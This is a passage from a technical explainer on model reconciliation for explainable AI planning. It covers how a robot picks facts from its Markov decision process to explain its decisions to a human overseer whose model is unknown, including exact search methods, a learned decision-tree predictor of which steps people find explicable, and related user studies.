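# Model-free model reconciliation: explaining a robot's decisions when the human's model is unknown

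## The explanation problem when a human's picture of the task differs from the robot's

Model reconciliation is a way of explaining an automated agent's decision to a person who holds different beliefs about the task. The agent, which may be a robot or software, tells the person facts from its own model of the task until the decision looks right to them too. The idea comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions. Most methods assume that the agent has a full description of what the person believes. Model-free model reconciliation is the harder case in which the agent has no such description.

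*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the harder case with a warehouse example. A robot carries packages from racks to a dispatch chute. It runs on a battery and recharges at a docking station, which also does quality checks. The robot has to stop there whenever it picks up a box labelled #013, the code for fragile. Its movements are predictable except on some cells of the floor, where it has a 0.25 probability of slipping and staying where it was. A new part-time employee oversees the operation. Every so often she sees the robot break off a delivery and drive to some spot on the floor, which is the docking station, and she doesn't understand why.

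The detour is correct, so the robot only has to decide what to tell her. It could recite its whole model, which would include whatever she is missing and require no knowledge of her, but that is far too much information. Sreedharan and colleagues later simulated this warehouse on a nine-by-nine grid. On that grid, if a state records the robot's position, whether it has picked up the box and whether it has visited the station, there are up to 81 × 2 × 2 = 324 states. With four directions of movement, that makes 1,296 state-action pairs, each with its own probabilities for what happens next. General statements such as "the robot slips on grey cells" would shorten the list considerably, but a real warehouse is much bigger than this one. Drawing on work in psychology and social science, Sreedharan and colleagues add that people prefer selective explanations, which ask them to revise only a few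 beliefs.

She could instead point at the action that puzzles her, but a reply with facts about that action may not correct her mistake. Suppose the robot is on its way to recharge and she marks the visit to the station. The obvious reply is that the station recharges the battery. If she thinks the battery is already full, she can accept this and still be puzzled, because she is wrong about the battery's charge, not about what docking does. Or suppose she has mixed up the box codes and expects the robot to stop at the station on the wrong trips. She would mark a turn on the warehouse floor, but the robot would need to tell her what the codes mean.

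More generally, such replies fail because a decision looks wrong by comparison with something else the robot could have done, and that alternative usually contains actions the robot never took. If the employee thinks the robot can drive through the racks, its route around them looks wasteful, and no fact about the cells on that route will change her mind. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) had already made this point about plans. Corrections that cover only the actions in the plan are short and easy to compute, but they can miss the false belief that makes another plan look better, and some of them may be unnecessary. Correcting every difference between the human's model and the robot's always works, but the list can be long, and the robot can only draw it up if it has the human's model.

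### The task as a Markov decision process

Talking precisely about which belief to correct requires a description of the task with separate parts that can be right or wrong one at a time. Here that description is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formalism for sequential decisions under uncertainty. Sreedharan and colleagues write it as $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma, \mu \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
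- $T(s, a, s')$ is the transition probability, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. People also call the transition probabilities the dynamics.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that transition.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.
- $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value from a state $s$, in the definition that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use, is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

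$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ the reward at time $t$. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state at once, and every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one. When the robot follows its policy it produces a trace, a sequence of steps that each consist of a state, an action and the next state. Because of the slipping, one policy can produce many different traces. The employee sees a few traces and never the policy behind them.

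The robot plans with one MDP, and the employee has another in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues give the two MDPs the same states and actions but let them differ in transition probabilities, rewards and discounting. Their list of parameters also includes the starting distribution, which would naturally represent the employee's false belief that the battery is full.

One wrong parameter can make a correct decision look bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route to the chute takes 10 moves, the detour through the station takes 20, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. In the robot's model, delivering a fragile box earns 10 if the station has inspected it and nothing otherwise. The detour is worth $10 \times 0.95^{20}$, about 3.6, and the direct route is worth 0. The employee thinks that any delivery earns 10. In her model the direct route is worth $10 \times 0.95^{10}$, about 6.0, and the detour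 is still worth 3.6, so the robot seems to be wasting time. If she learns that delivering an uninspected fragile box earns nothing, the detour is better in her model too.

Different discount factors can cause the same problem even when the human and the robot agree on rewards. Suppose an uninspected delivery earns 5 and an inspected one earns 10. The detour is better when $10\gamma^{20} > 5\gamma^{10}$, which holds when $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.933. A robot that plans with a discount factor of 0.95 takes the detour, but an overseer who uses 0.9 thinks it should have driven straight to the chute.

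### The origin of model reconciliation

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation in 2017 in response to earlier work on explaining plans, in which the planner justified its plan in terms of its own model. They called this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It may suit an engineer who is debugging the system and knows its model well, but it gives little help to someone who starts from a different model.

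One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, since otherwise it may topple. A person who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, but the robot plans to tuck its arm before driving. The explanation given to her is only that driving requires a tucked arm. She also doesn't know that driving requires a lowered torso or that tucking the arm lowers it. The explanation omits both facts because the robot's plan is already optimal in her model once she accepts the first, and further corrections would only make the explanation longer.

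The robot could also have avoided the need to explain by doing what the person expected. Researchers call such behaviour explicable, meaning consistent with what an optimal robot would do in the human's model. For Fetch, though, that would mean driving with the arm out. Model reconciliation instead keeps the robot's plan and changes the person's beliefs. It only helps when those beliefs cause the confusion. A person can have every parameter right and still fail to work out the long-run consequences of an action, and she would need another kind of explanation.

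The 2017 setting was classical planning, where actions have definite effects and the robot has a goal to reach. Sreedharan and colleagues later extended model reconciliation to MDPs, and *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) applies it to logic programs, which describe a task as a set of rules. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, used it for systems that mix discrete and continuous change, to explain why a planning problem has no solution.

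Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that the robot doesn't have direct access to the human's model and would have to learn it. To concentrate on generating explanations, they assumed that the robot already had this model, in the same formal language as its own. That was a reasonable way to start, but the assumption is a large one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic for robots that help people with disabilities, because a user would have to take the trouble to supply her entire mental model.

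### Three models

It might seem that the robot could learn what the employee believes by watching her work. To see why this mostly fails, it helps to follow Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, and keep three models apart:

- The robot's model, $M^R$, is what the robot plans with. It covers the battery, the box codes and the slippery cells.
- The human's model of her own task, $M^H$, covers what she can do and what she wants. For the employee this might be where she can walk, what she can lift and what her shift requires of her.
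- The human's model of the robot, $M^R_h$, is what she believes about the robot's task, actions and rewards. It holds her belief that the battery is full.

Whether $M^H$ or $M^R_h$ matters more depends on her role. In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) distinguish supervisors, teammates and end-users. An end-user wants help with her own goals, so the robot mainly needs $M^H$. A teammate has to plan her own actions around the robot's, so both models matter. A supervisor uses $M^R_h$ to judge what the robot does. The warehouse employee is a supervisor, as is nearly everyone for whom model reconciliation is the right tool.

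People's own behaviour comes from $M^H$. When the employee carries a fragile box to the chute herself, her route depends on her physical abilities and her instructions, so it gives no information about whether she thinks the robot needs charging. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati note in a footnote that past traces of human behaviour give information about $M^H$ but, in general, none about $M^R_h$. They make an exception for self-centred people who assume the robot's model is the same as their own. Another plausible exception is a person who steers the robot by remote control, since her commands depend on what she expects the robot to do in response. Neither exception applies to someone who only watches the robot from the warehouse floor.

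The 2019 method relies on the observer to say which of the robot's steps surprised her. This is much weaker evidence than a demonstration of what the robot should have done, but she may still be able to give it when she doesn't know the right action. Sreedharan and colleagues doubt that people can produce such demonstrations at all. Also, $M^R_h$ is a model of expectations, so the robot may not be able to carry out a plan that follows from it, as with Fetch and its untucked arm.

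Even a model learned from good data might not be usable for explanation, because it could describe the task in terms that the person doesn't think in. A correction that looks effective according to the model could then mean little to her. Sreedharan and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid reconstructing her model altogether.

### Two meanings of "model-free"

"Model-free" has an older and better-known meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from experience and the model is the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. According to Chen and colleagues, a model-based algorithm first estimates that model from data and then plans with it, while a model-free algorithm learns a policy or its values directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* summarizes the model-free approach as "Learn a controller without learning a model."

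In model-free model reconciliation, "model-free" means that the human's model is missing. The robot in the warehouse has a complete MDP of its own task, which it uses to compute its optimal policy and to generate everything it might tell the employee. It is therefore not model-free in the reinforcement-learning sense. The two senses are independent, so a robot that learned its task by trial and error could still have an explicit model of the person next to it.

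The shared vocabulary has led to at least one mistaken description. *On Model Reconciliation* wrongly reports that the 2019 method "applies reinforcement learning to solve the problem". Sreedharan and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call a labelling model, on people's judgements of individual steps. It predicts whether a person will find a step explicable after hearing certain messages. It does not learn a policy by trial and error or recover the transition probabilities or rewards that the person assumes.

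### Three routes without the human's model

A robot that lacks $M^R_h$ can try to predict the person's reactions with a classifier trained on the reactions of similar people. It can also try to infer the transition probabilities and rewards that would explain her behaviour or judgements. Or it can ask her questions to find where her model differs from its own.

The user can also start the conversation. In the system Besch and colleagues built for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, a user might ask why the robot can't grasp a "greenish cup". A language model matches her words to the robot's records, finds that they list a green mug as a known object but that the robot has not located one in the scene, and tells her so. If the mug is in plain view, she can object, and the system then corrects the robot's model instead of hers.

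## Explaining with a known human model in a Markov decision process

If the warehouse robot had the employee's model, it could test an explanation before giving it. It would copy her model, enter the corrections and check whether its decision is the best one under the corrected model. A robot without her model has to approximate this check. Sreedharan and colleagues set out the exact version for MDPs in their 2019 paper before turning to the harder case, where the model is unknown.

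### Overwriting part of the human's model

They collect everything that can differ between the two MDPs in one list of parameters, $\theta = \langle \theta_T, \theta_R, \theta_\gamma, \theta_\mu \rangle$, for the transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor and starting states. $\theta_T$ has a separate distribution over next states for each pair of a state and an action, and $\theta_R$ has a separate reward for each transition. An explanation is a set of parameters $\theta_E$ from the list, and the reconciliation operator $\mathcal{E}$ turns that set into a new model:

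$$\hat{M} = \mathcal{E}_{\langle M^R_h,\, M^R \rangle}(\theta_E)$$

The updated model $\hat{M}$ has the robot's values for the parameters in $\theta_E$ and the human's values for all the others. If $\theta_E$ is empty, $\hat{M}$ is the same as the human's original model, and if $\theta_E$ contains every parameter, $\hat{M}$ is the same as the robot's.

Every new value comes from the robot's model, so the robot can't use the operator to tell her something it believes is false, though it may be mistaken. The operator treats the whole distribution for a state and an action as one parameter, so correcting the chance of slipping on a cell also corrects the chance of moving on, and the probabilities still add up to 1. The operator models her as adopting exactly these values and changing nothing else, which real people may not do.

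A function $C$ assigns a cost to each set of parameters the robot could tell her about. In the simplest version, each parameter adds one unit, so the explanation with the lowest cost is the shortest. But because $C$ applies to whole sets, it could also assign a cost of one unit to a hundred parameters that one sentence covers, such as the slip probability on every grey cell.

### A decision that takes two corrections

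A policy is explicable to the human if it is optimal in her model. A set $\theta_E$ is a complete policy explanation if the robot's optimal policy is also optimal in $\hat{M}$, and it is minimally complete if no complete set has a lower cost. The full set of parameters is always complete.

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that saves 4 units of cost. It slips there with probability $p$, and a slip carries a penalty $L$. Without discounting, the shortcut is worth taking when the expected loss $pL$ is below 4. In the robot's model, $p$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 20, so the expected loss is 2 and the robot gains 2 units on average. The employee believes that $p$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 100, which makes the expected loss 50, so she would reject the shortcut.

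The slip probability belongs to $\theta_T$ and the penalty to $\theta_R$, so the robot can correct one without the other. Her expected loss falls to $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ if the robot tells her only that the probability is 0.1, and to $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ if it tells her only that the penalty is 20. Both figures are still above 4. After both corrections, her expected loss is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, and she agrees with the robot. The minimally complete explanation therefore has two messages, one for each number. A robot that tested each message only on its own would miss this explanation.

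The definition requires the policy to be exactly optimal in the updated model and assumes that she can work out what is optimal. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, suggest relaxing it for people who plan less precisely, by accepting a plan whose cost is within a small margin of the best one. After a single message, the shortcut looks 6 units worse than the long way round, so someone who overlooks differences of that size would need only one of the two messages.

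### Policies and observed behaviour

For an overseer, who sees only traces, Sreedharan and colleagues give a second definition. A trace $\tau$ is explicable if some policy $\pi$ that is optimal in the human's model would produce it with a probability above a threshold $\delta$:

$$P_{M^R_h}(\tau \mid \pi) > \delta$$

A set $\theta_E$ is a complete behaviour explanation for a group of traces if every trace passes this test in $\hat{M}$. As before, the minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation with the lowest cost.

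The threshold is there because an unlikely event can surprise people even when they know it is possible, but its value is hard to choose. If $\delta$ were 0.2, a slip on the shortcut would be inexplicable even to someone with the robot's exact model, which gives it a probability of 0.1, so no explanation could help. Long traces are also a problem. The warehouse robot has a 0.75 chance of not slipping on each slippery cell, so its chance of crossing ten of them without a slip is $0.75^{10}$, or about 0.056. If $\delta$ were 0.1, that uneventful trip would count as surprising.

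Sreedharan and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero. A trace from the robot's fixed policy is then explicable only if each action is optimal in the human's model and each outcome is possible in it, however unlikely.

A behaviour explanation can be shorter than a policy explanation because it only has to cover what the person saw. If the robot didn't slip on a particular trip, the explanation doesn't have to justify what the robot would have done after slipping. A policy explanation has to cover that case, along with states that almost never occur.

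A behaviour explanation can also be longer than a policy explanation. Suppose another employee has the right penalty in her model but thinks the robot never slips on the shortcut. Taking the shortcut is optimal in her model, so the policy needs no explanation. But if she then sees the robot slip, which her model rules out, the robot has to correct $p$.

The two definitions also treat starting states differently. An optimal policy doesn't depend on where the robot starts, so a policy explanation never has to correct $\theta_\mu$. The employee who thinks the battery is full could read the entire policy, agree that a robot with a low battery should recharge, and still be puzzled by the trip she is watching. Her mistake matters only when explaining the trace, and only if the trace's probability includes that of its first state.

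The right definition depends on what the person is doing. Policy explanations suit someone who is deciding with the system what it should do, as in decision support, while behaviour explanations suit an overseer. Behaviour is also more practical to explain, because hardly anyone can read through a policy that covers hundreds of states. A system that explains policies would need to summarize them first and let the user look up the details. Sreedharan and colleagues mostly deal with behaviour for this reason.

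### How wrong a policy looks

Completeness is a yes-or-no property, but a policy can look slightly wasteful or completely absurd. The inexplicability score measures the difference. It compares the value of the robot's policy with the value of the best policy, both computed in the human's model:

$$IE(\pi, M^R_h) = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu^R_h}\!\left[V^{\pi}(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu^R_h}\!\left[V^{\pi^*}(s)\right] \right|$$

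Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy in her model and $\mu^R_h$ is her distribution of starting states. If the robot always starts at the shortcut, its policy has a score of $50 - 4 = 46$ for the first employee. Either message alone lowers the score to 6, and both together lower it to 0. The score is an average over starting states, so a score of 0 is a slightly weaker condition than being explicable. The policy might still look wrong in states she thinks the robot will never reach.

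A robot can also lower the score by choosing a different policy, which may be cheaper than explaining the best one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, combine the two options for classical planning. Their planner minimizes

$$|E| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections, the bracket is the extra cost of the plan compared with the robot's best one, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between them. In the shortcut example, the long way round needs no messages but leaves the robot 2 units worse off, for a total of $2\alpha$. The shortcut needs two messages and has no extra cost, for a total of 2. The robot should therefore take the shortcut and explain it if $\alpha$ is above 1, and go the long way if it is below.

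In a search-and-rescue task with a real robot, the best route required three corrections to a human commander's map. Another route required only one, but the robot had to clear rubble to use it. A related user study, reported in a 2018 preprint of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, suggests how much a robot may give up by doing what people expect. On average, the robot's optimal plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. Plans that were already optimal on the human's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16.

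### Searching for the cheapest explanation

The original 2017 paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave a search for the lowest-cost complete set in classical planning, and Sreedharan and colleagues propose a similar search for MDPs. Their search starts from the human's model and adds corrections one at a time, trying lower-cost sets first. It stops at the first set that makes the robot's plan optimal in the updated model.

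With $n$ differences there are $2^n$ possible sets, so the shortcut example has only 4, but ten differences give 1,024. A short explanation is found early, because only $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$ of those 1,024 sets contain three corrections or fewer. Still, the search has to solve another planning problem for each set it tries. Chakraborti and colleagues timed the search on BlocksWorld, a standard test problem about stacking blocks. It took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten, depending on the problem.

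The explanations the search found were often much shorter than the full list of differences. In BlocksWorld and in Rover, a planetary exploration problem, the models differed in ten places, and one to three corrections were enough. In Logistics, which is about delivering packages, the models differed in five places and every problem needed four or five corrections, so the explanations were little or no shorter than the full list.

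Chakraborti and colleagues tried two ways of speeding it up. One was to start with corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the human expects. This roughly halved the time on some BlocksWorld problems but made little difference in Rover. The other was to replace the test of optimality with quicker checks, such as whether the robot's plan works and whether each of its actions contributes to it. On two of the four Logistics problems, this cut the time from over 90 seconds to 36 but returned only three of the five corrections needed for a complete explanation, so the listener would still have had reason to prefer another plan.

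For an MDP, the robot can test a policy explanation without planning from scratch, by computing the value of its own policy in $\hat{M}$ and checking whether a different first action would do better in any state. If none would, the policy is optimal in $\hat{M}$. Testing a behaviour explanation takes more work, because the person may have in mind any optimal policy that agrees with what she saw, so the robot has to find the optimal values in $\hat{M}$. For both kinds of explanation, each additional difference doubles the number of possible sets of differences.

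The person can make the search easier by naming the alternative she expected. The robot then only has to show that its plan is better than that one, which may take fewer corrections than showing it is better than every alternative.

### Explanations that stop working

A minimally complete explanation leaves some of the person's false beliefs in place, so learning another true fact later can make the plan look wrong to her again. In the Fetch example, the person accepted the plan once she knew that driving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate action to lower it, because she still doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

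The same thing can happen with the shortcut. Consider a third employee, with invented numbers, who thinks that it saves only 1 unit, that the slip probability is 0.02 and that the penalty is 100. The robot's values are still 4, 0.1 and 20. Her opinion depends on which facts she has heard:

| Facts she has heard | Saving | Expected loss | Accepts the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | No |
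| Saving | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Penalty | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Slip probability | 1 | 10 | No |
| Saving and penalty | 4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Saving and slip probability | 4 | 10 | No |
| Penalty and slip probability | 1 | 2 | No |
| All three | 4 | 2 | Yes |

The robot can convince her with one message, about either the saving or the penalty, so the minimally complete explanation is not unique. But if she hears only one of these messages and later learns the true slip probability, which she had underestimated, she will reject the shortcut again. An explanation is monotonic if no further fact from the robot's model can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation here includes both the saving and the penalty. After hearing both, she accepts the shortcut whether or not she learns the slip probability.

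Monotonic explanations are usually longer and harder to find than minimally complete ones. In BlocksWorld they had three to five corrections instead of two or three, and Chakraborti and colleagues' search took between 5 and 18 minutes to find them, compared with about two minutes at most for the minimally complete ones. The extra effort seems more worthwhile for an overseer who will keep learning about the robot than for a visitor who watches it once.

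If several explanations tie under the cost function, the definitions don't rank them, but people may still prefer one. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types* (2019) compared kinds of correction that researchers had treated as equivalent and found that people preferred those about the effects of actions. For Fetch, this suggests telling someone that tucking the arm lowers the torso rather than telling her what driving requires. A designer could build this preference into the cost function.

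### How people gave and used these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and two co-authors tested these ideas on people in two studies. They presented the results in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* at a 2019 human-robot interaction conference. In both studies, a robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside has an outdated map. The robot's and commander's models differed only in the map, mainly in where rubble blocked the way, and the researchers knew both. The tasks were classical planning problems, so participants never had to reason about slip probabilities or rewards.

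In the first study, participants played the robot. Each explained 12 plans by marking changes on a colleague's map. Twelve people had to convince the colleague that the plan was correct and optimal, and another ten had to do so with as little information as possible. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the first group mostly marked every difference between the maps, perhaps because there were few differences and no time limit. The second group mostly gave minimally complete explanations, so people can evidently keep explanations short when asked. The instructions told everyone to annotate the map, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have chosen to explain the plans by correcting the map. Many also added written comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with an alternative's.

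Some participants left out facts that the colleague could work out by watching. If the robot drives through a corridor that her map shows as blocked, she can conclude that the corridor is clear. The definition of a behaviour explanation includes only what the robot tells her, not what she learns from the trace.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander in a game with 12 maps. They saw a plan and had to decide whether it was optimal or merely good enough. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could skip a map without losing points or give up 5 points for an explanation. For the robot's optimal plans, the game chose at random among a minimally complete explanation, a list of all differences and a list of differences that affected the actions in the plan.

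Most of the people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. With the incomplete lists, they could generally tell that the plan would work even where the list didn't prove it was optimal. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. These results support the idea that people can use corrections to a model to evaluate a plan. But the accuracy analysis left out everyone who didn't ask for an explanation, and no comparison group judged the same plans without help, so we can't tell from these results how much the explanations improved people's judgement.

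The theory was less successful at predicting when people would want an explanation. They asked for one about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map. About 40% of the time when the plan was suboptimal on their map, they didn't ask, although the theory predicted they would. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed the unnecessary requests partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and both kinds of mismatch to people's limited ability to work out the best plan. The exact rates are uncertain. The 2018 preprint bases them on 447 plans, although 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324, and only 40 of the 447 were optimal on the participant's map.

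## Learning to predict which robot actions will surprise a person

In the commander study, people often asked for explanations that they didn't need according to the theory, and did without ones that they did need. Evidently they don't react exactly as an optimal planner with a few wrong beliefs would. So a robot that predicts people's reactions by planning in the human's model can mispredict them even if it has the right model.

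The 2019 method skips this planning. Researchers tell people some facts about the robot, let them watch it work and ask which of its steps they find explicable. The researchers then train a classifier on the answers to predict how another person will react to a step after hearing certain facts. To explain a decision, the robot searches for an easily communicated set of facts after which the classifier predicts the person will find little surprising.

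### Messages and labels

The robot starts with a list of explanatory messages, $\Psi = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$, each with a cost. A message gives the robot's value for one or more parameters, and Sreedharan and colleagues let the level of detail vary with the audience. A message for engineers might give the slip probability on grey cells as 0.25, while one for laypeople might state only that the robot sometimes slips there. The list can omit parameters that don't affect the decision. If the robot's model describes a state by named facts, such as whether the robot is holding a box, templates can generate the text of the messages automatically.

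To collect data, researchers show an observer a random subset of the messages and then play one of the robot's trips. She marks each step as explicable or not. Each training example consists of a step, the set of messages she has read and her answer. For example, the step might be the robot's move right from cell (1, 2) to cell (2, 2), and the set might contain only the message about slipping.

Sreedharan and colleagues define the ideal answer using the updated model from the exact method:

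$$\mathcal{L}(\langle s, a, s' \rangle, \{m_1, \dots, m_k\}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if an optimal policy in } \hat{M} \text{ could produce } \langle s, a, s' \rangle \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the human's model after she has accepted the messages, and 1 means explicable. The robot can't compute this function because it doesn't have her model, so it learns an approximation, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$, from people's answers. Learning has an advantage over the exact method, which relies on the assumption that people plan perfectly. If observers tend to plan badly or misread a message in the same way, the classifier can learn to predict that too.

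The classifier has no input describing the individual user, so the training observers must have much the same model of the robot as the person who gets the explanation. With several types of user, the robot would need a classifier for each. Sreedharan and colleagues also assume that the order of the messages doesn't matter, that the robot and the user share a vocabulary, and that the robot represents the task in at least as much detail as the user does.

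Their classifier is a decision tree, which sorts each case by a series of yes-or-no questions. In the warehouse, one question might be whether the robot is turning towards the station and, if it is, the next might be whether the observer has read that fragile boxes need inspection. Because each question can depend on earlier answers, a tree can represent messages that only work together, like the slip probability and the penalty in the shortcut example. It can also represent a message that makes a step look wrong again.

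### Choosing what to say

With a trained classifier, the robot explains a trace by choosing the subset $\hat{\Psi}$ of its messages that solves

$$\underset{\hat{\Psi} \subseteq \Psi}{\arg\min} \; \left[ C(\hat{\Psi}) + \alpha \sum_{i=0}^{n} \left( 1 - \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\langle s_i, a_i, s_{i+1} \rangle, \hat{\Psi}) \right) \right]$$

The sum counts the steps that the classifier predicts she will still find inexplicable after hearing the messages. The factor $\alpha$ is the message cost that the robot will accept to have one fewer such step.

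Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message adds 1 to the total the robot minimizes and each predicted inexplicable step adds $\alpha$. The classifier predicts six inexplicable steps on the detour if the robot says nothing, one if it says that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, and none if it also says that this box is fragile. The totals are $6\alpha$ for silence, $1 + \alpha$ for the inspection rule alone and 2 for both messages. The robot should say nothing if $\alpha$ is below 0.2, give only the rule if it is between 0.2 and 1, and give both messages if it is above 1.

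The user study described below had seven messages, so there are $2^7 = 128$ subsets to compare. For a trip of 20 steps, that means 2,560 predictions from a small decision tree, which a computer makes almost instantly. The exact search would instead have to solve a planning problem for each subset it tried. But the number of subsets doubles with every new message, so 20 messages would give more than a million.

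Counting steps means that one puzzling decision may count ten times if observers mark every step of a long detour, but only once if they mark just the turn. A designer therefore needs to know how people use the labels to choose $\alpha$ sensibly.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati later described a stricter version for classical planning, in which the robot looks for the set of messages that takes the least effort to communicate and after which the classifier predicts that every step is explicable. In the exact method, telling the person everything always works, but a learned classifier may predict that she will find some step inexplicable whatever she hears, in which case the stricter version has no solution.

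### Earlier work on labelling plans

The idea of learning people's labels predates using them to choose explanations. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) assumed that people make sense of a robot's actions by assigning them to tasks. Someone watching a rover might label its actions "collect", "store" or "observe". If she couldn't assign a task to an action, such as a move straight back to where the rover had just been, she left its label empty, and the action counted as inexplicable. A plan's explicability was the share of its actions that had a label.

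Their classifier was a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once, so the label of one action can depend on the labels of its neighbours. The robot used this classifier to choose plans. In a simulated rover task, a classifier trained on 1,000 examples predicted scores only roughly, mostly between 50% and 150% of the true ones. In a separate test, plans chosen using a classifier trained on 1,900 examples were generally more explicable than plans chosen at random.

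Zhang and colleagues also tested the approach on a real robot that built towers from heavy and light blocks. The blocks looked the same to people, so a plan that moved two light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one seemed wasteful. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot's optimal plans and of plans generated with the classifier. They labelled 77.8% of the actions in the optimal plans as explicable, compared with 97.3% in the classifier-based plans. On a ten-point scale for comprehensibility, the optimal plans averaged 6.92 and the classifier-based plans averaged 9.65.

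To achieve this, the robot had to lift heavy blocks. Telling people which blocks were heavy might have worked as well and let the robot use its best plan, but the classifier had no input for messages. Sreedharan and colleagues added that input in 2019. They also replaced the task labels with yes-or-no labels and judged each step on its own, which is enough if the observer considers only the current state as the robot describes it.

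"Model-Free Model Reconciliation" also argues that its data are easier to collect than Zhang and colleagues'. Their classifier has to compare plans, so it needs a balanced sample of explicable and inexplicable ones, and nobody knows a good way to sample the space of all plans evenly. The 2019 method needs only trips that follow the robot's optimal policy, combined with random sets of messages.

This saving means that the classifier gets no examples of steps the robot wouldn't take, so there is little reason to trust it for comparing the robot's best plan with one that needs less explaining. The procedure also doesn't guarantee balanced data. In the user study, only about 7% of the labels in the test set were "inexplicable".

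### Reactions instead of beliefs

No part of the classifier corresponds to a transition probability or a reward in the human's model. Suppose one employee is puzzled by the turn towards the station because she thinks the battery is full, and another because he has never heard of inspections. If neither has read any messages, both mark the turn as inexplicable. A classifier could predict these answers perfectly without representing either belief. It could also predict which messages would change their answers, but the robot couldn't use it to work out what route they expected or how bad they think a late delivery is.

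The classifier doesn't represent the employee's beliefs, which is a limitation when the task changes. In the user study, it took the robot's coordinates as input, so if the warehouse moved its docking station, the researchers would have to collect new labels. A robot that had learned the employee's MDP could update the station's position in that model and plan again.

People supply an answer for each training example, and the tree is fitted to those answers. This is supervised classification, though *On Model Reconciliation* describes it as reinforcement learning. The later search for the best subset of messages involves no learning. The simulations may have contributed to the mistake, because Sreedharan and colleagues built them with a software library called SimpleRL.

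The mistake could mislead a reader about the evidence. The 2019 method shows people random messages during training, and its classifier receives no feedback on the explanations the robot later chooses. A reinforcement learner that chose explanations would instead try them on people and learn from the results.

### Simulated observers

Sreedharan and colleagues first checked whether a decision tree could learn the labels given by simulated observers. They used the warehouse and modified versions of two standard test problems, Taxi and Four Rooms. In Taxi, a taxi on a six-by-six grid picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. In Four Rooms, an agent on a nine-by-nine grid moves through connected rooms to reach a goal.

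Each test used an observer model made by copying the robot's MDP and giving three randomly chosen parameters new random values. In the warehouse, the parameters that could change were the positions of the box and the station, the penalty for each step, the slip probabilities and the discount factor. Each parameter had one message.

The robot then followed its optimal policy from a random starting state. For each trip, the simulated observer received a random subset of the messages and replaced her values with the robot's. She labelled a step inexplicable if, in her updated model, another action was better or the outcome had zero probability. The tree's inputs were the state, the action and the messages she had received.

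In Four Rooms and the warehouse, each tree had 900 training and 100 test examples. Taxi had only about 220 and 28, because every new subset of messages meant solving another planning problem. With 28 test examples, one error changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Sreedharan and colleagues ran 20 such tests in each domain, plotted average accuracy against the amount of training data, and concluded that a simple tree could easily model the effect of messages.

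The task was fairly easy, however. Messages about the parameters that hadn't changed made no difference, so each observer could have at most $2^3 = 8$ updated models. The robot's policy has one action for each state, and the warehouse has up to 324 states. Leaving aside slips, that makes at most $8 \times 324 = 2{,}592$ combinations with potentially different labels, and 900 examples can cover a good part of them. Sreedharan and colleagues don't report how well a tree would do without the messages as input, which would show how much the messages contributed.

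Each tree was also tested on the same observer it had learned from. These observers planned perfectly, believed every message and never contradicted themselves. The simulations therefore support the claim that a tree can learn the reactions of someone who behaves according to the theory. The user study examined whether real people agree with each other enough for the method to work.

### The user study

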